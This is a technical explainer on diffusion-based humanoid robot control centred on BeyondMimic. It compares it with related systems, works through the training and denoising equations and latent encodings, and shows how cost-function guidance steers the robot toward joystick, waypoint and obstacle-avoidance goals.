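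Steering can widen the gap because it pulls the plan toward a goal and away from the recorded movements. *Diffuse-CLoC* (Huang, Truong and colleagues, 2025) compared a steered planner and tracker with its own model, which predicts states and actions together. The paper tested the planner at five replanning intervals, from every step to every 32 steps (about one second). The table gives the planner's best result on each task, though no single interval was best for all of them.

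| Task in simulation | Planner and tracker | Diffuse-CLoC |
|---|---|---|
| Falls during a 30-second walk with pushes | 26% | 16% |
| Success in crossing an area with 15 pillars | 83% | 96% |
| Success in jumping a box 30 to 50 cm tall | 22% | 71% |
| Falls while moving between fixed poses | 38% | 31% |

The difference is largest for the jump, where steering produced plans that the tracker could not perform. Changing the replanning interval didn't solve the problem. Replanning at every step made the movement less natural, and none of the jumps succeeded. Replanning once a second gave smoother movement, but the character reacted too late. It fell in 44% of the walks and crossed the pillars only 22% of the time.

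This is good evidence against combining a steered planner with an off-the-shelf tracker, but weaker evidence against pairing a planner with a tracker in general, because Huang and colleagues don't report giving their tracker the extra training that CLoSD's tracker received.

### A model of actions alone

A model that outputs commands directly avoids the errors that occur when a separate tracker follows a plan incorrectly. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) introduced this approach for robots that handle objects and reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods across 15 tasks. PDP applied it to simulated people, which have much less room for error because they must keep their balance.

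Truong and colleagues compared PDP with an ordinary network trained on the same data to give one answer. The two followed reference motions about equally well, with PDP completing 97.1% of unfamiliar recordings and the ordinary network 97.8%, which makes sense because the reference leaves little choice about what to do next. PDP did better where several responses were reasonable. It recovered from 96% of unfamiliar pushes, against 81% for the ordinary network, and carried out 57% of written instructions such as "a person dances", against 12%. A merged model also has several reasonable responses whenever its recordings diverge, so these results support using diffusion for BeyondMimic.

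However, PDP can't easily take on a new kind of goal after training, because joint commands alone don't show where the body will go. Predicting that would require simulating the motors, the body and each contact with the floor. In BeyondMimic, joint commands are an even poorer guide to the body's movement, because its soft joints rarely reach their target angles. PDP can follow written instructions because it was trained on labelled examples, but a new kind of instruction would require new labels and another training run.

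Predicting further ahead is also difficult for a model that predicts only actions. PDP survived 96% of unfamiliar pushes when it predicted one action at a time, but only 4% when it was trained to predict twelve, even though it still recalculated after every step. Truong and colleagues suspect that training gave the distant actions as much weight as the next one, which matters most for balance. This is a serious problem for a steerable model, which has to predict at least some way ahead.

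### States and actions together

Predicting both states and actions gives the user a movement to compare with the goal and gives the robot a command to execute. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced this idea with a system called Diffuser. It represents a plan as a grid in which each column contains the state and action at one moment. The diffusion model removes noise from the whole grid at once, so a goal at the end of the plan can affect what happens at the beginning.

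In one test, Diffuser had to cross mazes to goals that changed on every attempt. It averaged 129 on a scale where 100 matches a reference expert, while a leading reinforcement-learning method scored 17. In another test, a single model handled three block-stacking tasks, and only the steering changed between them. It averaged 54 out of 100, compared with 8 for the better of two alternatives. A model trained only on straight paths also produced a V-shaped path by joining two paths where they crossed.

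These results showed that one model could serve new goals and recombine what it had learned, but on much easier problems than humanoid balance. On a benchmark of simple simulated walkers, Diffuser scored 77.5, about the same as existing methods, and Liao and colleagues describe its robustness as limited.

Decision Diffuser, from *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (2022), gets its actions from a separate network, an inverse dynamics model that infers which action leads from one state to the next. According to *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning* (2026), using this separate network helped in predictable environments, but the advantage disappeared as the environments became more random, which is discouraging for a robot on a real floor. The separate network also partly restores the division between planning and control, so Huang and colleagues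 group Decision Diffuser with planners and trackers, while Liao and colleagues group it with the joint models.

Diffuse-CLoC keeps the predicted actions but controls more carefully what they depend on. Its network is a transformer, which processes a sequence of items and learns how much each should draw on the others. Each state can draw on all other states, past and future, but not on actions. Each action can draw only on earlier actions and on states up to its own moment.

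Steering is meant to let the future affect the next command, and it does so indirectly. A goal changes the predicted future states, these affect the network's internal representation of the present state, and the next action depends on that representation. When Huang and colleagues let actions draw on future states directly, success among the pillars fell from 96% to 58%, probably because distant predictions are noisy and contain errors. When they restricted each item to its neighbours in time, as in Diffuser, the character never reached the goal.

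Diffuse-CLoC also predicts states further ahead than actions. Its best version predicted 32 states, about one second of movement, and 16 actions. When the model predicted states only half a second ahead, the character circled among the pillars and almost never got through. At two seconds, the success rate was only 19%, because the character followed poor long-range predictions and changed course too late.

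A separate group, Wu, Karunratanakul and colleagues (2025), tested a similar joint model, *UniPhys*, against CLoSD, which uses a separate planner. UniPhys reached 85% of goals at a jog, compared with 64% for CLoSD, and its movement was less than half as jerky. CLoSD reached all the distant goals at a walk, compared with 95% for UniPhys, and viewers matched its movements to the right written instruction more often (62% versus 56%). A joint model seems to help most with smoothness and demanding movements, but a separate planner can still be better at producing what a user describes in words.

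*NaP-Control* (2026) raises two objections to steering UniPhys and Diffuse-CLoC at run time. The repeated gradient calculations make control slow and sometimes unstable, and the model adapts to a new task without any training on it. BeyondMimic is designed to work without that training.

### Producing the training data

For the August 2025 version, Liao and colleagues first trained tracking policies on walking recordings. A diffusion model takes time to compute a command, so the robot has moved by the time the command arrives. The team therefore added random delays to the simulated training, so that the diffusion model would learn behaviour that tolerates late commands.

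The researchers then ran the finished policies in simulation and recorded the states and actions. They varied the robot's simulated physical properties during these runs. PDP and Diffuse-CLoC did not need this variation because their characters would stay in simulation.

The merged model needs training data that includes small mistakes and how to correct them. If the data contains only perfect performances and the model bends the robot's knee a little too far, the robot leans into a posture that never occurred in the data. The model's next command is then probably worse, and the robot may fall within a second.

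PDP collects examples of recovery by disturbing the expert's actions. If the expert commands a knee angle of 0.50 radians, the simulator might execute 0.56. The robot sways, and the expert responds with a correction. The dataset pairs the disturbed states with the expert's own commands (0.50 and then the correction), not the executed 0.56.

For PDP, Truong and colleagues tested recovery from pushes that also appeared in the training data. A model trained on undisturbed runs stayed up only 3% of the time. Adding disturbed states with the faulty commands raised this to about 60%, and storing the expert's intended commands instead raised it to 100%. Liao and colleagues describe their data collection as similar to that of PDP and Diffuse-CLoC. However, Huang and colleagues suspect that the disturbances caused the jittery feet in some of their results.

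The merged model in the August experiments learned from walking recordings, so the experiments don't show whether it could also learn the cartwheels and spinning jumps in that paper. Separate tracking policies produced those moves. Diffuse-CLoC had already combined walking, running, crawling and jumping, but only in simulation. According to 商傳媒, the later version of BeyondMimic also learned from running, dancing, martial arts and cartwheels.

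### Training the network

At time t, the network receives the recent history

Oₜ = [sₜ₋₄, aₜ₋₄, …, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ]

and learns to produce the trajectory

τₜ = [aₜ, sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁, …, sₜ₊₁₆, aₜ₊₁₆]

Here s is a state and a is an action. The history contains the four previous steps and the present state. The trajectory starts with the action to take now and extends 16 steps into the future.

For each training example, the program adds noise to a recorded trajectory τ. At noise level k, with k = 0 meaning no noise, the result is

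τᵏ = √cₖ × τ + √(1 − cₖ) × ε

The random numbers ε come from a bell curve centred on zero. The constant cₖ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains and is close to 0 at high noise levels.

The network sees τᵏ, the history and the noise level, and outputs τ̂, its estimate of the clean trajectory. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

L = mean of (τ̂ − τ)²

This is the squared difference between the estimated and recorded trajectories, averaged over the numbers in them. Like Diffuse-CLoC, BeyondMimic leaves actions further in the future out of the average. It includes only eight predicted actions, which avoids the trouble PDP had with long sequences of commands.

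To generate a movement, the software fills a trajectory with random numbers and cleans it in 20 steps. Each step starts with the network's estimate τ̂, from which the software calculates the noise that the trajectory must contain if the estimate is right:

ε̂ = (τᵏ − √cₖ × τ̂) ÷ √(1 − cₖ)

For example, suppose one number in the trajectory is currently 1.0 and cₖ is 0.64, so that the two square roots are 0.8 and 0.6. If the network estimates the clean value as 0.5, the implied noise is (1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5) ÷ 0.6 = 1. The software then moves to the next lower noise level:

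τᵏ⁻¹ = αₖ × (τᵏ − γₖ × ε̂ + σₖ × z)

The coefficient γₖ sets how much of the estimated noise to remove, and αₖ rescales the result to suit the new level. The term σₖ × z adds a little noise, where z is a new set of random numbers and σₖ sets their size. Adding this noise is part of the standard procedure for drawing varied samples. The three coefficients follow a fixed schedule, and the network learns only how to estimate the clean trajectory.

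States and actions have separate noise levels, so k stands for a pair, kₛ and kₐ. In Diffuse-CLoC, training also draws a separate level for every moment. Sometimes it pairs a nearly clean movement with very noisy commands, and the network must predict which commands would produce that movement. Other times it does the reverse. Separate levels are useful when some parts of a trajectory are known better than others. For instance, a user could fix a future pose by giving it zero noise and let the model fill in the movement around it.

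The August settings are close to those of Diffuse-CLoC:

| Setting | BeyondMimic, August 2025 | Diffuse-CLoC |
|---|---|---|
| Past steps | 4 | 4 |
| Future states | 16 | 32 |
| Predicted actions that count in training | 8 | 16 |
| Denoising steps in training | 20 | 20 |
| Transformer layers | 6 | 6 |
| Attention heads | 4 | 8 |
| Parameters | 19.95 million | 19.95 million |

The network has about 20 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than a modern language model. Its attention heads work in parallel to combine information from different items in the sequence.

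The most important difference is the shorter horizon. If BeyondMimic's steps were as long as those in Diffuse-CLoC, 16 of them would cover about half a second, the horizon at which the simulated character got lost among the pillars. This suggests that the August model was better suited to immediate commands than to finding a route through a crowded room, though the simulation used a different body and a harder course, so it doesn't show that 16 steps are too few for the G1.

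### Positions or joint angles

Liao and colleagues tested two ways to describe a state. Both include the position, velocity and orientation of the robot's root, but they represent the rest of the body differently.

One state representation uses the angle and speed of every joint, which takes 67 numbers for a G1 with 29 joints, including nine for the root. The other uses the position and velocity of every body part in three dimensions, which would take 189 numbers for 30 body parts. Joint angles are more compact. In principle they are also more complete, since the position of a forearm, for example, doesn't show whether it has twisted about its own length.

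The team compared the two descriptions on two tasks, with 50 runs in each condition. In the push test, the simulated robot walked for 15 seconds while a sudden push every second changed its velocity by up to 0.5 metres per second. In the joystick test, the robot had to walk forward, walk backward, turn left and turn right for three seconds each, steered by a cost that compared its predicted velocity with the command. A run failed if the robot fell or did not follow the commands.

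| State description | Walking under pushes | Joystick commands |
|---|---|---|
| Body positions | 100% | 80% |
| Joint angles | 72% | 0% |

Liao and colleagues attribute the difference to errors adding up along a limb. Suppose a straight leg has a 30 cm thigh and a 30 cm shin, and the model's predictions for the hip, knee and ankle are each wrong by 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) in the same direction. The hip error swings the whole 60 cm leg, which moves the ankle by 60 × 0.05 = 3 cm. The knee error swings the shin and adds 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 cm, so the ankle is 4.5 cm out of place. All three errors add up at the sole, tilting it by 0.15 radians (almost 9 degrees), which could easily make the robot stumble instead of landing flat.

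If the model predicts positions directly, a 1 cm error at the knee doesn't shift the predicted foot, though the foot can have its own error. The predicted body parts may not fit together perfectly. For example, the shin may be 31 cm long in one frame and 29 cm in the next. This matters less than it would for a planner, because the robot executes the predicted actions and doesn't have to reproduce the predicted body.

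Differences this large over 50 runs are very unlikely to be due to chance. The individual rates are less precise: the 80% for joystick control, or 40 successes in 50 runs, is compatible with a true rate from about two thirds to 90%. The runs also can't show how much the result would change if the team retrained each model from a different random start.

The joystick cost depends only on the velocity of the root, which both descriptions represent in the same way, so the joint-angle model could express the goal despite its 0% result. Liao and colleagues report that it failed quickly even after careful tuning, probably because it was already fragile and steering pushed it further from the movements it had learned. Even with no goal to follow, it had fallen in 28% of the push tests. A model therefore needs to be able to stay upright without steering before it can be steered, and the choice between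 angles and positions can decide whether it does.

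## Making one skill lead into another

The merged model in the August 2025 experiments was trained only on walking, so it never had to do much more than turn, stop or reverse. A robot that can also run, kick and turn cartwheels must be able to switch between these skills without falling. Liao and colleagues promise "dynamic composition" in their November abstract, but the term could refer to several abilities, some much harder than others.

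### What combining skills can mean

The simplest way to combine skills is to perform them one after another in a fixed order. A tracking policy does this whenever the recording it follows contains such a sequence. One movement in the August tests, for example, goes from walking to crawling, but the human performer worked out the transition and the policy copied it.

To join separately learned skills, a system has to choose their order and start each one from wherever the last one left the robot. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to choose the order. The model calls separate skills for walking to a place, picking things up and opening drawers, and it can change its next decision when an action or a transition fails. Takara Truong, Guy Tevet and C. Karen Liu worked on both *HomeBody* and BeyondMimic.

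Switching on command is harder, since the user may ask for a kick when the robot has one foot in the air. The evidence for BeyondMimic is strongest for this kind of composition. 网易's *Science Robotics：机器人会空翻并不稀奇，伯克利、斯坦福团队搞定了“什么时候该空翻”* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the journal article, describes a robot that changes between walking and running as the commanded speed changes. The robot can also go from joystick-controlled walking into a tumble, a spin kick or a flip kick, and back to walking.

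The evidence is stronger for the change of speed than for the acrobatics. Frontier's entry on Liao and colleagues includes going from walking to running among the results the later preprint showed on the physical robot, but no switch from walking into a kick or a tumble. The robot did perform kicks and aerial cartwheels, but it used separate tracking policies that had learned them from recordings. 网易 does not make clear whether the acrobatic switches took place on the robot or in simulation.

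The robot can also blend two skills by performing parts of both at once, such as walking while swinging a tennis racket. This is difficult because a fast swing twists the torso, and the legs have to compensate. In the demonstrations that 网易 and Frontier describe, the robot always switches from one whole-body movement to another, so they are not evidence of blending.

In a weak sense, BeyondMimic routinely produces movements that appear in no recording. A robot that walks around a chair takes a path nobody recorded, though each step resembles steps in the data. Motion inpainting could go further, because the model has to generate the movement between fixed poses. That movement might be new or a close copy of a passage in the training data. Telling which would require comparing it with the most similar recorded movement, and neither account mentions such a comparison.

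### How a model gets trapped in one skill

In August, Liao and colleagues used a geometric picture to describe the difficulty of changing skills. Each point in an abstract space stands for one short trajectory, and similar trajectories lie close together. As the robot performs a skill, its successive trajectories trace a curve through this space. Walking forms a loop, because each stride ends much as it began. A cartwheel forms an arc that starts from one upright stance and ends at another.

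The model can change skills where the curves of two skills meet. The curves for walking straight and turning left meet often because the body is in nearly the same pose at every footfall. If the curves are far apart, steering may fail to move the trajectory from one to the other, and the model continues with its current skill. Liao and colleagues wrote that this happens "often" but gave no count.

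A much simplified example shows why distance matters. Suppose one number describes each predicted trajectory. Ordinary walking is at 0, a turning step at 0.3 and a cartwheel at 1. The training examples of each skill form a bell-shaped cluster with a spread of 0.1, and the clusters are equally large. When a trajectory moves away from the walking cluster, the model pulls it back with a strength of

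pull = distance ÷ spread²

At a distance of 0.1 from the walk, the pull back toward it is 0.1 ÷ 0.01 = 10. If no other skill were nearby, a cost function that pushes toward higher numbers with a constant strength of 10 would make the trajectory settle at 0.1, which is a slightly odd walk.

The turning step is close enough to walking that a push of 10 easily moves the trajectory from one to the other. The turning cluster overlaps the walking cluster and starts pulling the trajectory forward early on, so the backward pull never exceeds about 5. For the cartwheel, the backward pull rises to about 44 before the cartwheel cluster takes over, so the same push leaves the robot walking.

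If the user raised the push to 45, the trajectory would cross the gap but settle at 1.45, well beyond any cartwheel in the training data. A cost that weakened near the goal would reduce the overshoot, but it would still have to be strong in the gap, where there is no training data and the model's predictions are least reliable.

Diffusion offers one way around this barrier. In the first denoising steps, noise makes the clusters overlap, so a modest push can decide which one the trajectory ends up in. However, if ordinary walking never leads directly to a cartwheel in the training data, then given a history of ordinary walking, the model will assign a cartwheel an extremely low probability at every noise level.

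On a real robot, the change from one skill to another also has to be physically possible. To turn a cartwheel, a person steps into a lunge with raised arms, reaches for the floor and kicks the back leg over. A G1 in the middle of an ordinary stride has the wrong pose and too little rotation, so it first has to take a step that leads into the lunge. In the dance recording that contains a cartwheel, the performer enters the lunge from a dance step, so the model has to generate motion that connects walking to some point in that approach.

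The model's short prediction horizon makes this harder. The later version predicts 0.64 seconds ahead, according to Frontier's entry. A cartwheel takes about a second, so a prediction that begins mid-stride may end before the robot is upside down. A cost function that rewards only the inverted pose would then do little to guide the robot's first step.

Distinct skills don't always lie far apart. Diffuse-CLoC completed most of its box jumps using ordinary joint commands. A running jump begins with a running step, so the curves for running and jumping are probably close together at take-off.

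### Replacing commands with latents

In the August version, the diffusion model generates a command for each of the G1's 29 joints. In the later version, 商傳媒 reports, a variational autoencoder first compresses the commands into a shorter code, called a latent, and the diffusion model works with these latents.

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns a command into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent, and the decoder is trained to recover the command from it. To fit a command into fewer numbers, the networks have to use patterns in the commands. For instance, if the left hip and left knee usually move together during a step, one number can describe much of what both joints do.

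A plain autoencoder can leave large gaps between its latents. It might place walking commands in one region and cartwheel commands in another, with nothing in between, and a latent from the gap could decode to nonsense. The variational version discourages this by adding randomness. For each number in the latent, the encoder gives an average μ and a spread s, and the program draws

z = μ + s × ε

where ε is a random number from a bell curve with a spread of 1. The decoder must produce the right command from any z that is likely to be drawn, so it learns to give similar commands for neighbouring latents.

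The encoder could defeat the purpose by making s tiny and placing the averages far apart. The training loss therefore has two parts:

L = (a − â)² + β × D

D = ½ × (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

Here a is the original command and â is the decoder's reconstruction. The first part penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second, summed over all the numbers in the latent, penalises distributions that differ from a standard bell curve centred on zero. D is 0 when μ = 0 and s = 1, but about 6.3 when μ = 3 and s = 0.1, which describes a narrow region far from the centre. This penalty draws the regions for different commands toward the centre and makes them overlap.

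The constant β balances the two parts. The gaps return if β is too small, but if it is too large, the latents carry so little information that a sharp push-off may come out weak, which is particularly bad for a cartwheel.

These are the standard equations for a variational autoencoder. Neither 商傳媒 nor 网易 gives BeyondMimic's exact loss, any encoder or decoder inputs besides the command and its latent, or the order in which the team trained the parts. In most latent diffusion systems, engineers train the autoencoder first, freeze it, encode the training data, then train the diffusion model on the resulting latents.

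According to 网易, the new model still predicts states alongside its actions. In the notation used for the August model, the trajectory becomes

τₜ = [zₜ, sₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₂, …]

with a latent z in place of each command a. After denoising, the decoder turns the latent for the present moment into joint commands.

### What the decoder knows about the body

The decoder can handle some of the balancing if it receives the robot's current state along with the latent. Given only the latent, it always produces the same joint targets for that latent, whether the robot is upright or tipping to the left. If it also receives the joint angles and the tilt of the body, the same latent can lead to a firmer push from the left ankle when the robot leans that way. The latent then describes what kind of movement to make, and the decoder adjusts the joint targets to the robot's state.

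An earlier system for simulated characters used the second approach. In *Universal Humanoid Motion Representations for Physics-Based Control* (2023), which the August preprint on BeyondMimic cites, Zhengyi Luo and colleagues trained a policy to imitate a very large collection of human movements. They then distilled the policy into an encoder and a decoder with a variational bottleneck between them. The encoder compresses what the character should do next into a latent, and the decoder combines this latent with the character's current pose and velocities to produce an action.

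Luo and colleagues also trained a third network, called a prior, which predicts the likely next latents from the character's current state. In most states, only a small share of latents makes sense. During a landing, for example, the latents for starting a sprint are of little use. Drawing latents at random from the prior produced long, stable and varied human-like movement without any reference motion.

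This is a form of composition, since the character drifts from one movement to another, but the user can't control where it goes. To give the character a task, the team used reinforcement learning to train another policy. This policy chose latents instead of the joint commands an ordinary policy would choose, and the decoder kept the resulting movement human-like. Luo's later thesis, *Learning Universal Humanoid Control*, presents the latent space as a general-purpose control prior for reusing learned motor skills.

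In BeyondMimic, the diffusion model replaces both the prior and the task policy. Like the prior, it generates latents that suit the robot's recent movement, but it generates a whole sequence of them, along with the body movement that should result. A cost function can therefore guide the selection of a sequence while the robot is operating. Luo's latent space requires another round of reinforcement learning for each new task, though that training can account for rewards much more than 0.64 seconds away.

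### Why latents might help

A smooth latent space could make it easier to move from walking to a cartwheel. If steering pulls a model halfway between two continuations and the model works with raw commands, it may output something close to their average. When one continuation needs a hard push from the right leg and the other needs that leg to swing freely, a half-strength push works for neither.

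With latents, the halfway point decodes to a command that resembles those in the decoder's training data, so the robot is more likely to move coherently. It might take a longer step with a lowered torso, for example, from which it might be able to start a cartwheel. In the earlier example, the clusters would be closer together and the pull back toward walking would be weaker.

A smooth latent space guarantees only that neighbouring latents give similar commands at a single moment, not that a series of those commands adds up to a physically possible transition. Compressing the commands also cannot give the robot the rotation it needs, so the diffusion model still has to learn which sequences work.

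Besides helping with transitions, latents could reduce shaking. Every diffusion model makes small errors. When the model outputs raw joint commands, its errors go straight to the robot's 29 joints and may shake it. When it outputs latents, a decoder turns them into joint commands. The decoder can produce only certain combinations of commands, so it would filter out some of the errors. This would matter more when the robot balances on its hands, which tolerates much less shaking than walking does.

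### The cartwheel comparison

The main published test of the latent encoding is a cartwheel in simulation. According to Frontier's summary of the later preprint, the latent diffusion model succeeded 95% of the time, while a version without the encoding succeeded 5% of the time.

Exact rates of 5% and 95% require at least 20 trials of each version, and even with only 20, a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The individual rates are less certain. With 19 successes in 20 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to over 99%. With 95 in 100, it could be from roughly 89% to 98%. Frontier does not give the number of trials or say whether the team trained each version more than once. A second training run might produce a somewhat better or worse model of either kind.

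The entry also leaves out what the robot was doing before the cartwheel, which matters even more for interpreting the result. Trials that all began with ordinary walking would test the transition and the cartwheel together, while trials that began near the take-off would mostly test whether the model could perform a difficult movement at all.

The result is strong evidence that the latent encoding made cartwheels possible for this model. It is much weaker evidence that a smooth latent space made it easier to change skills, since a decoder that filtered out shaking could have produced the same numbers. Starting the versions with and without latents in the lunge, at the right speed and with the arms already raised, could separate the two explanations. If the version without latents still failed 95% of the time, its problem would be the cartwheel itself, whereas if it usually succeeded, the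 problem would be the transition.

Varying β would test the role of smoothness more directly. A plain autoencoder with a latent of the same size would still compress the commands, but its training would not push it to fill the gaps. If it performed as well as the variational autoencoder, compression alone could explain the improvement.

A single movement also can't show how widely the improvement applies. The cartwheel is a sensible choice because it is unlike walking and hard to fake, but some other pairs of skills may be harder to connect. For example, to go from a crawl to a kick, the robot must first stand up, which takes longer than the model predicts ahead.

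### Repeating the same movement

According to Frontier's entry, Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the later model can still get stuck repeating a motion pattern, among other failures. The entry gives no frequency or cause.

Short memory is one plausible cause. If the later model kept the August version's history of four previous steps and divides its 0.64 seconds into 16 steps, that history covers 0.16 seconds. This is far less than one stride, and too short to show whether the robot has just done a dance step once or ten times.

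Suppose a dancer in a recording repeats a two-second step three times and then moves on. The body is in nearly the same position at the end of each repetition, and in two of the three cases another repetition follows. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly but doesn't track how many repetitions it has done will repeat the step with a probability of 2/3 each time. It will do more than six repetitions in a row about 9% of the time, although the dancer did only three.

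Switching to another skill is less likely when the current movement fills most of a recording. If a performer takes 100 steps before breaking into a run, the training data contains about 99 examples of a step followed by another step and one of a step leading to a run. Steering can raise the chance of the rare continuation, but only during the brief part of the stride when a change is possible. In the picture from August, the trajectory keeps circling a loop and passes the exit each time.

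Latents do not obviously solve this problem, because they change how the model represents commands but not how much of the past it receives. A longer history might help, but it would make the network slower. An extra input that marks progress through a movement, like the one in DeepMimic, might also help, but someone would have to decide where each movement begins and ends, which the merged model was supposed to make unnecessary.

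Other groups handle transitions differently. Wu and colleagues designed UniPhys to generate movement in short pieces, each continuing from the last, with a stabilising technique that keeps small errors from building up. *Robot Motion Transition with a Human Motion Prior* (October 2026), which cites BeyondMimic, treats the transition as a separate problem. It also cites research on in-betweening, in which a model generates the movement between two poses or clips chosen by an animator.

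## Stating a new task as a cost function

A user of BeyondMimic sends the robot to a door by writing a cost function that is lower for predicted trajectories ending nearer the door. The function may be only one line long and is not used in training.

Liao and colleagues demonstrated three such tasks in August 2025: following a joystick, walking to a waypoint and avoiding obstacles. All three use the same trained model and mathematics, and differ only in the cost function.

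### Combining natural movement with a goal

The robot needs a trajectory that is both natural and useful for the task. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, combines the two requirements:

p(τ | good) = p(τ) × p(good | τ) ÷ p(good)

Here p(τ) is the probability the trained model gives a trajectory τ, given the robot's recent behavior. The term p(good | τ) is the probability that τ is good for the task, and p(good) is the average of that probability over all trajectories the model could produce, weighted by p(τ). The left side describes the movements the user wants, which are likely under the model and also serve the goal.

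Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log p(τ | good) = log p(τ) + log p(good | τ) − log p(good)

The software improves a trajectory through small changes, so it needs only the gradient, written ∇. The gradient lists how fast a quantity rises as each number in the trajectory increases. The last term is the same for every trajectory, so its gradient is zero. The software therefore doesn't have to calculate p(good), which would mean considering every possible movement.

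The cost G enters through a definition:

p(good | τ) ∝ exp(−G(τ))

Each additional unit of cost makes a trajectory about 2.7 times less likely to count as good. The logarithm of this expression is −G plus a constant, which gives

∇ log p(τ | good) = ∇ log p(τ) − ∇G(τ)

The first term on the right is the model's score, the direction that makes the trajectory more like the training data. The denoising network already supplies it, because the score is the network's estimate of the noise in the trajectory, negated and rescaled. The second term is the direction in which the cost falls fastest. Only this term depends on the task, so a new task requires no training.

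Suppose a single number, forward speed, describes the whole trajectory. The model's training data has speeds in a bell curve around 0.8 metres per second with a spread of 0.2, and the user asks for 1.2. With a cost of ½ × (speed − 1.2)², multiplied by a guidance strength w, the two terms balance where

(0.8 − speed) ÷ 0.2² + w × (1.2 − speed) = 0

| Guidance strength w | Resulting speed |
|---|---|
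| 1 | 0.82 m/s |
| 25 | 1.00 m/s |
| 225 | 1.16 m/s |

The result is always a compromise between the recorded speeds and the commanded one. Bayes' rule doesn't determine the strength w, because the exponential in the definition of "good" is a choice and a stricter version would be just as valid, so someone has to set w by trying different values.

The derivation is exact for clean trajectories. During denoising, the trajectory still contains noise, and the correct second term would average over all the clean movements it could turn into. Applying the cost directly to the noisy trajectory is an approximation. It is least accurate in the early steps, when the trajectory is mostly noise and its distance to the door is a poor estimate of the final movement's distance.

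The technique is called classifier guidance because it came from image generation, where a classifier trained to recognise dogs, for example, supplied the gradient that steered a picture toward a dog. BeyondMimic uses a cost function instead of a classifier. The survey *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026) describes related uses in other robots, including a flying manipulator whose guidance accounts for the weight of its payload. It also describes a system for designing manipulators that gets the gradient from a learned physics model, so the cost doesn't have to be a hand-written formula.

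### How a change in the states reaches the motors

A cost such as distance to the door depends only on the predicted states, so its gradient with respect to the actions is zero and guidance never adjusts a motor command directly.

Guidance shifts the predicted states. At the next denoising step, the network receives the shifted states together with actions that are still noisy, and estimates a clean trajectory in which the states and actions are consistent. Its training data paired longer strides with the actions that produced them, so if guidance has moved the predicted pelvis forward, the network's estimate of the actions shifts toward a harder push-off. This happens in each of the 20 denoising steps, so the actions can adjust to the states gradually. The latent version works the same way, with latents in place of actions.

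A distant goal can affect the next action only through the network's representation of the present state. Huang and colleagues examined the attention in Diffuse-CLoC's network to see whether this happened. As a character approached a box, the network attended most to the predicted moment when the character would reach the box, and states before and after drew on that moment. The present state still depended more on the past than on the future. This reliance on the past protected the present state from errors in distant predictions, but Huang and colleagues also blame it for characters that responded slowly to guidance.

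The calculation limits what a user can ask for. The cost has to change smoothly with the trajectory so that it has a slope to follow. Whether the robot knocks over a cup is a yes-or-no outcome with no slope, but the user can instead write a cost that rises as the hand gets closer to the cup. The cost must also be computed from quantities the model predicts. BeyondMimic's states contain positions, orientations and velocities but no contact forces, so the user can't directly ask the robot to press a door gently.

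### Following a joystick

The joystick cost compares the predicted velocity of the robot's root with the commanded velocity at every step t′ of the prediction:

G = ½ × Σ ‖v(t′) − command‖²

The symbol Σ means a sum over the steps, and the double bars give the length of the difference. If the model predicts a forward speed of 0.5 metres per second and the user commands 0.8, the difference is 0.3 and each step adds 0.045 to the cost, for a total of 0.72 over 16 future steps. The negative gradient at each step is 0.3 forward, and it shrinks to zero as the prediction approaches the command.

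The cost function does not specify how the legs and arms move or the rhythm of the steps. The model supplies these details. The main practical advantage over a reward for walking is that the designer does not have to discourage strange gaits.

The command is two numbers, forward and sideways velocity, and the published formula has no term for the direction the robot faces. If the user asks for leftward motion, a sidestep and a left turn can both satisfy the cost, and the recordings determine which is more likely. Huang and colleagues included heading and height in the gamepad control for their simulated characters, which removes this ambiguity.

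### Reaching a point and stopping

For a waypoint, the obvious cost is the squared distance between the robot and the goal. Diffuse-CLoC uses it. However, this cost contains nothing about speed, so a robot can arrive at full stride, overshoot and have to come back. BeyondMimic adds a penalty on speed that takes over near the goal:

G = Σ [(1 − e^(−2d)) × distance² + e^(−2d) × speed²]

The weights depend on d, the distance in metres, and add up to 1. They are equal at about 35 cm. The last two columns below give the size of the gradient at one predicted step for a robot moving at 1 metre per second.

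| Distance | Weight on distance | Weight on speed | Pull toward the goal | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.98 | 0.02 | 3.93 | 0.04 |
| 1 m | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.35 m | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 m | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 1.34 |

At 2 m, the robot is free to walk quickly. At 20 cm, slowing down lowers the cost much more than getting closer does.

When the software calculates the gradient, it treats d, the distance to the goal, as a constant. Otherwise, the gradient would include the fact that backing away lowers the weight on speed. At 20 cm from the goal and 1 metre per second, where that weight is high, this effect would make the gradient push the robot away with a strength of about 1.16 instead of pulling it closer with a strength of 0.13.

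A robot walking at 1 metre per second covers only 64 cm within the later version's prediction horizon. If the waypoint is 5 m away, no predicted trajectory reaches it, but the cost still steers the robot towards it by favouring trajectories that end a little nearer. This pull towards the waypoint grows with distance, and at 10 m it is about 20, five times as strong as at 2 m. A guidance strength that suits a nearby waypoint may therefore be too high for a distant one unless the software caps the pull or the user sets waypoints closer together.

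### Avoiding obstacles

To avoid a chair, the software must calculate how close each part of the robot's body will come to it. It uses a signed distance field, a function that takes any point in the room and returns the distance to the nearest surface, with negative values inside an object. In the demonstrations, motion-capture cameras located the obstacles and waypoints, according to the BeyondMimic project page.

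The software treats each body part as a sphere and subtracts the sphere's radius from the distance between its center and the obstacle to get the gap x. It then turns the gap into a cost and adds up the costs for all body parts and all predicted time steps, so a robot whose torso clears a table still gets a high cost if its hand would hit the edge.

A natural choice for this cost is −ln(x), which rises without limit as the gap closes. But the logarithm is infinite at contact and undefined inside the obstacle. This would be a constant nuisance, because a trajectory that starts as random noise will often pass through the furniture. Liao and colleagues use a relaxed barrier, which follows the logarithm down to a threshold δ and then continues as a parabola:

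B = −ln(x), if x is at least δ

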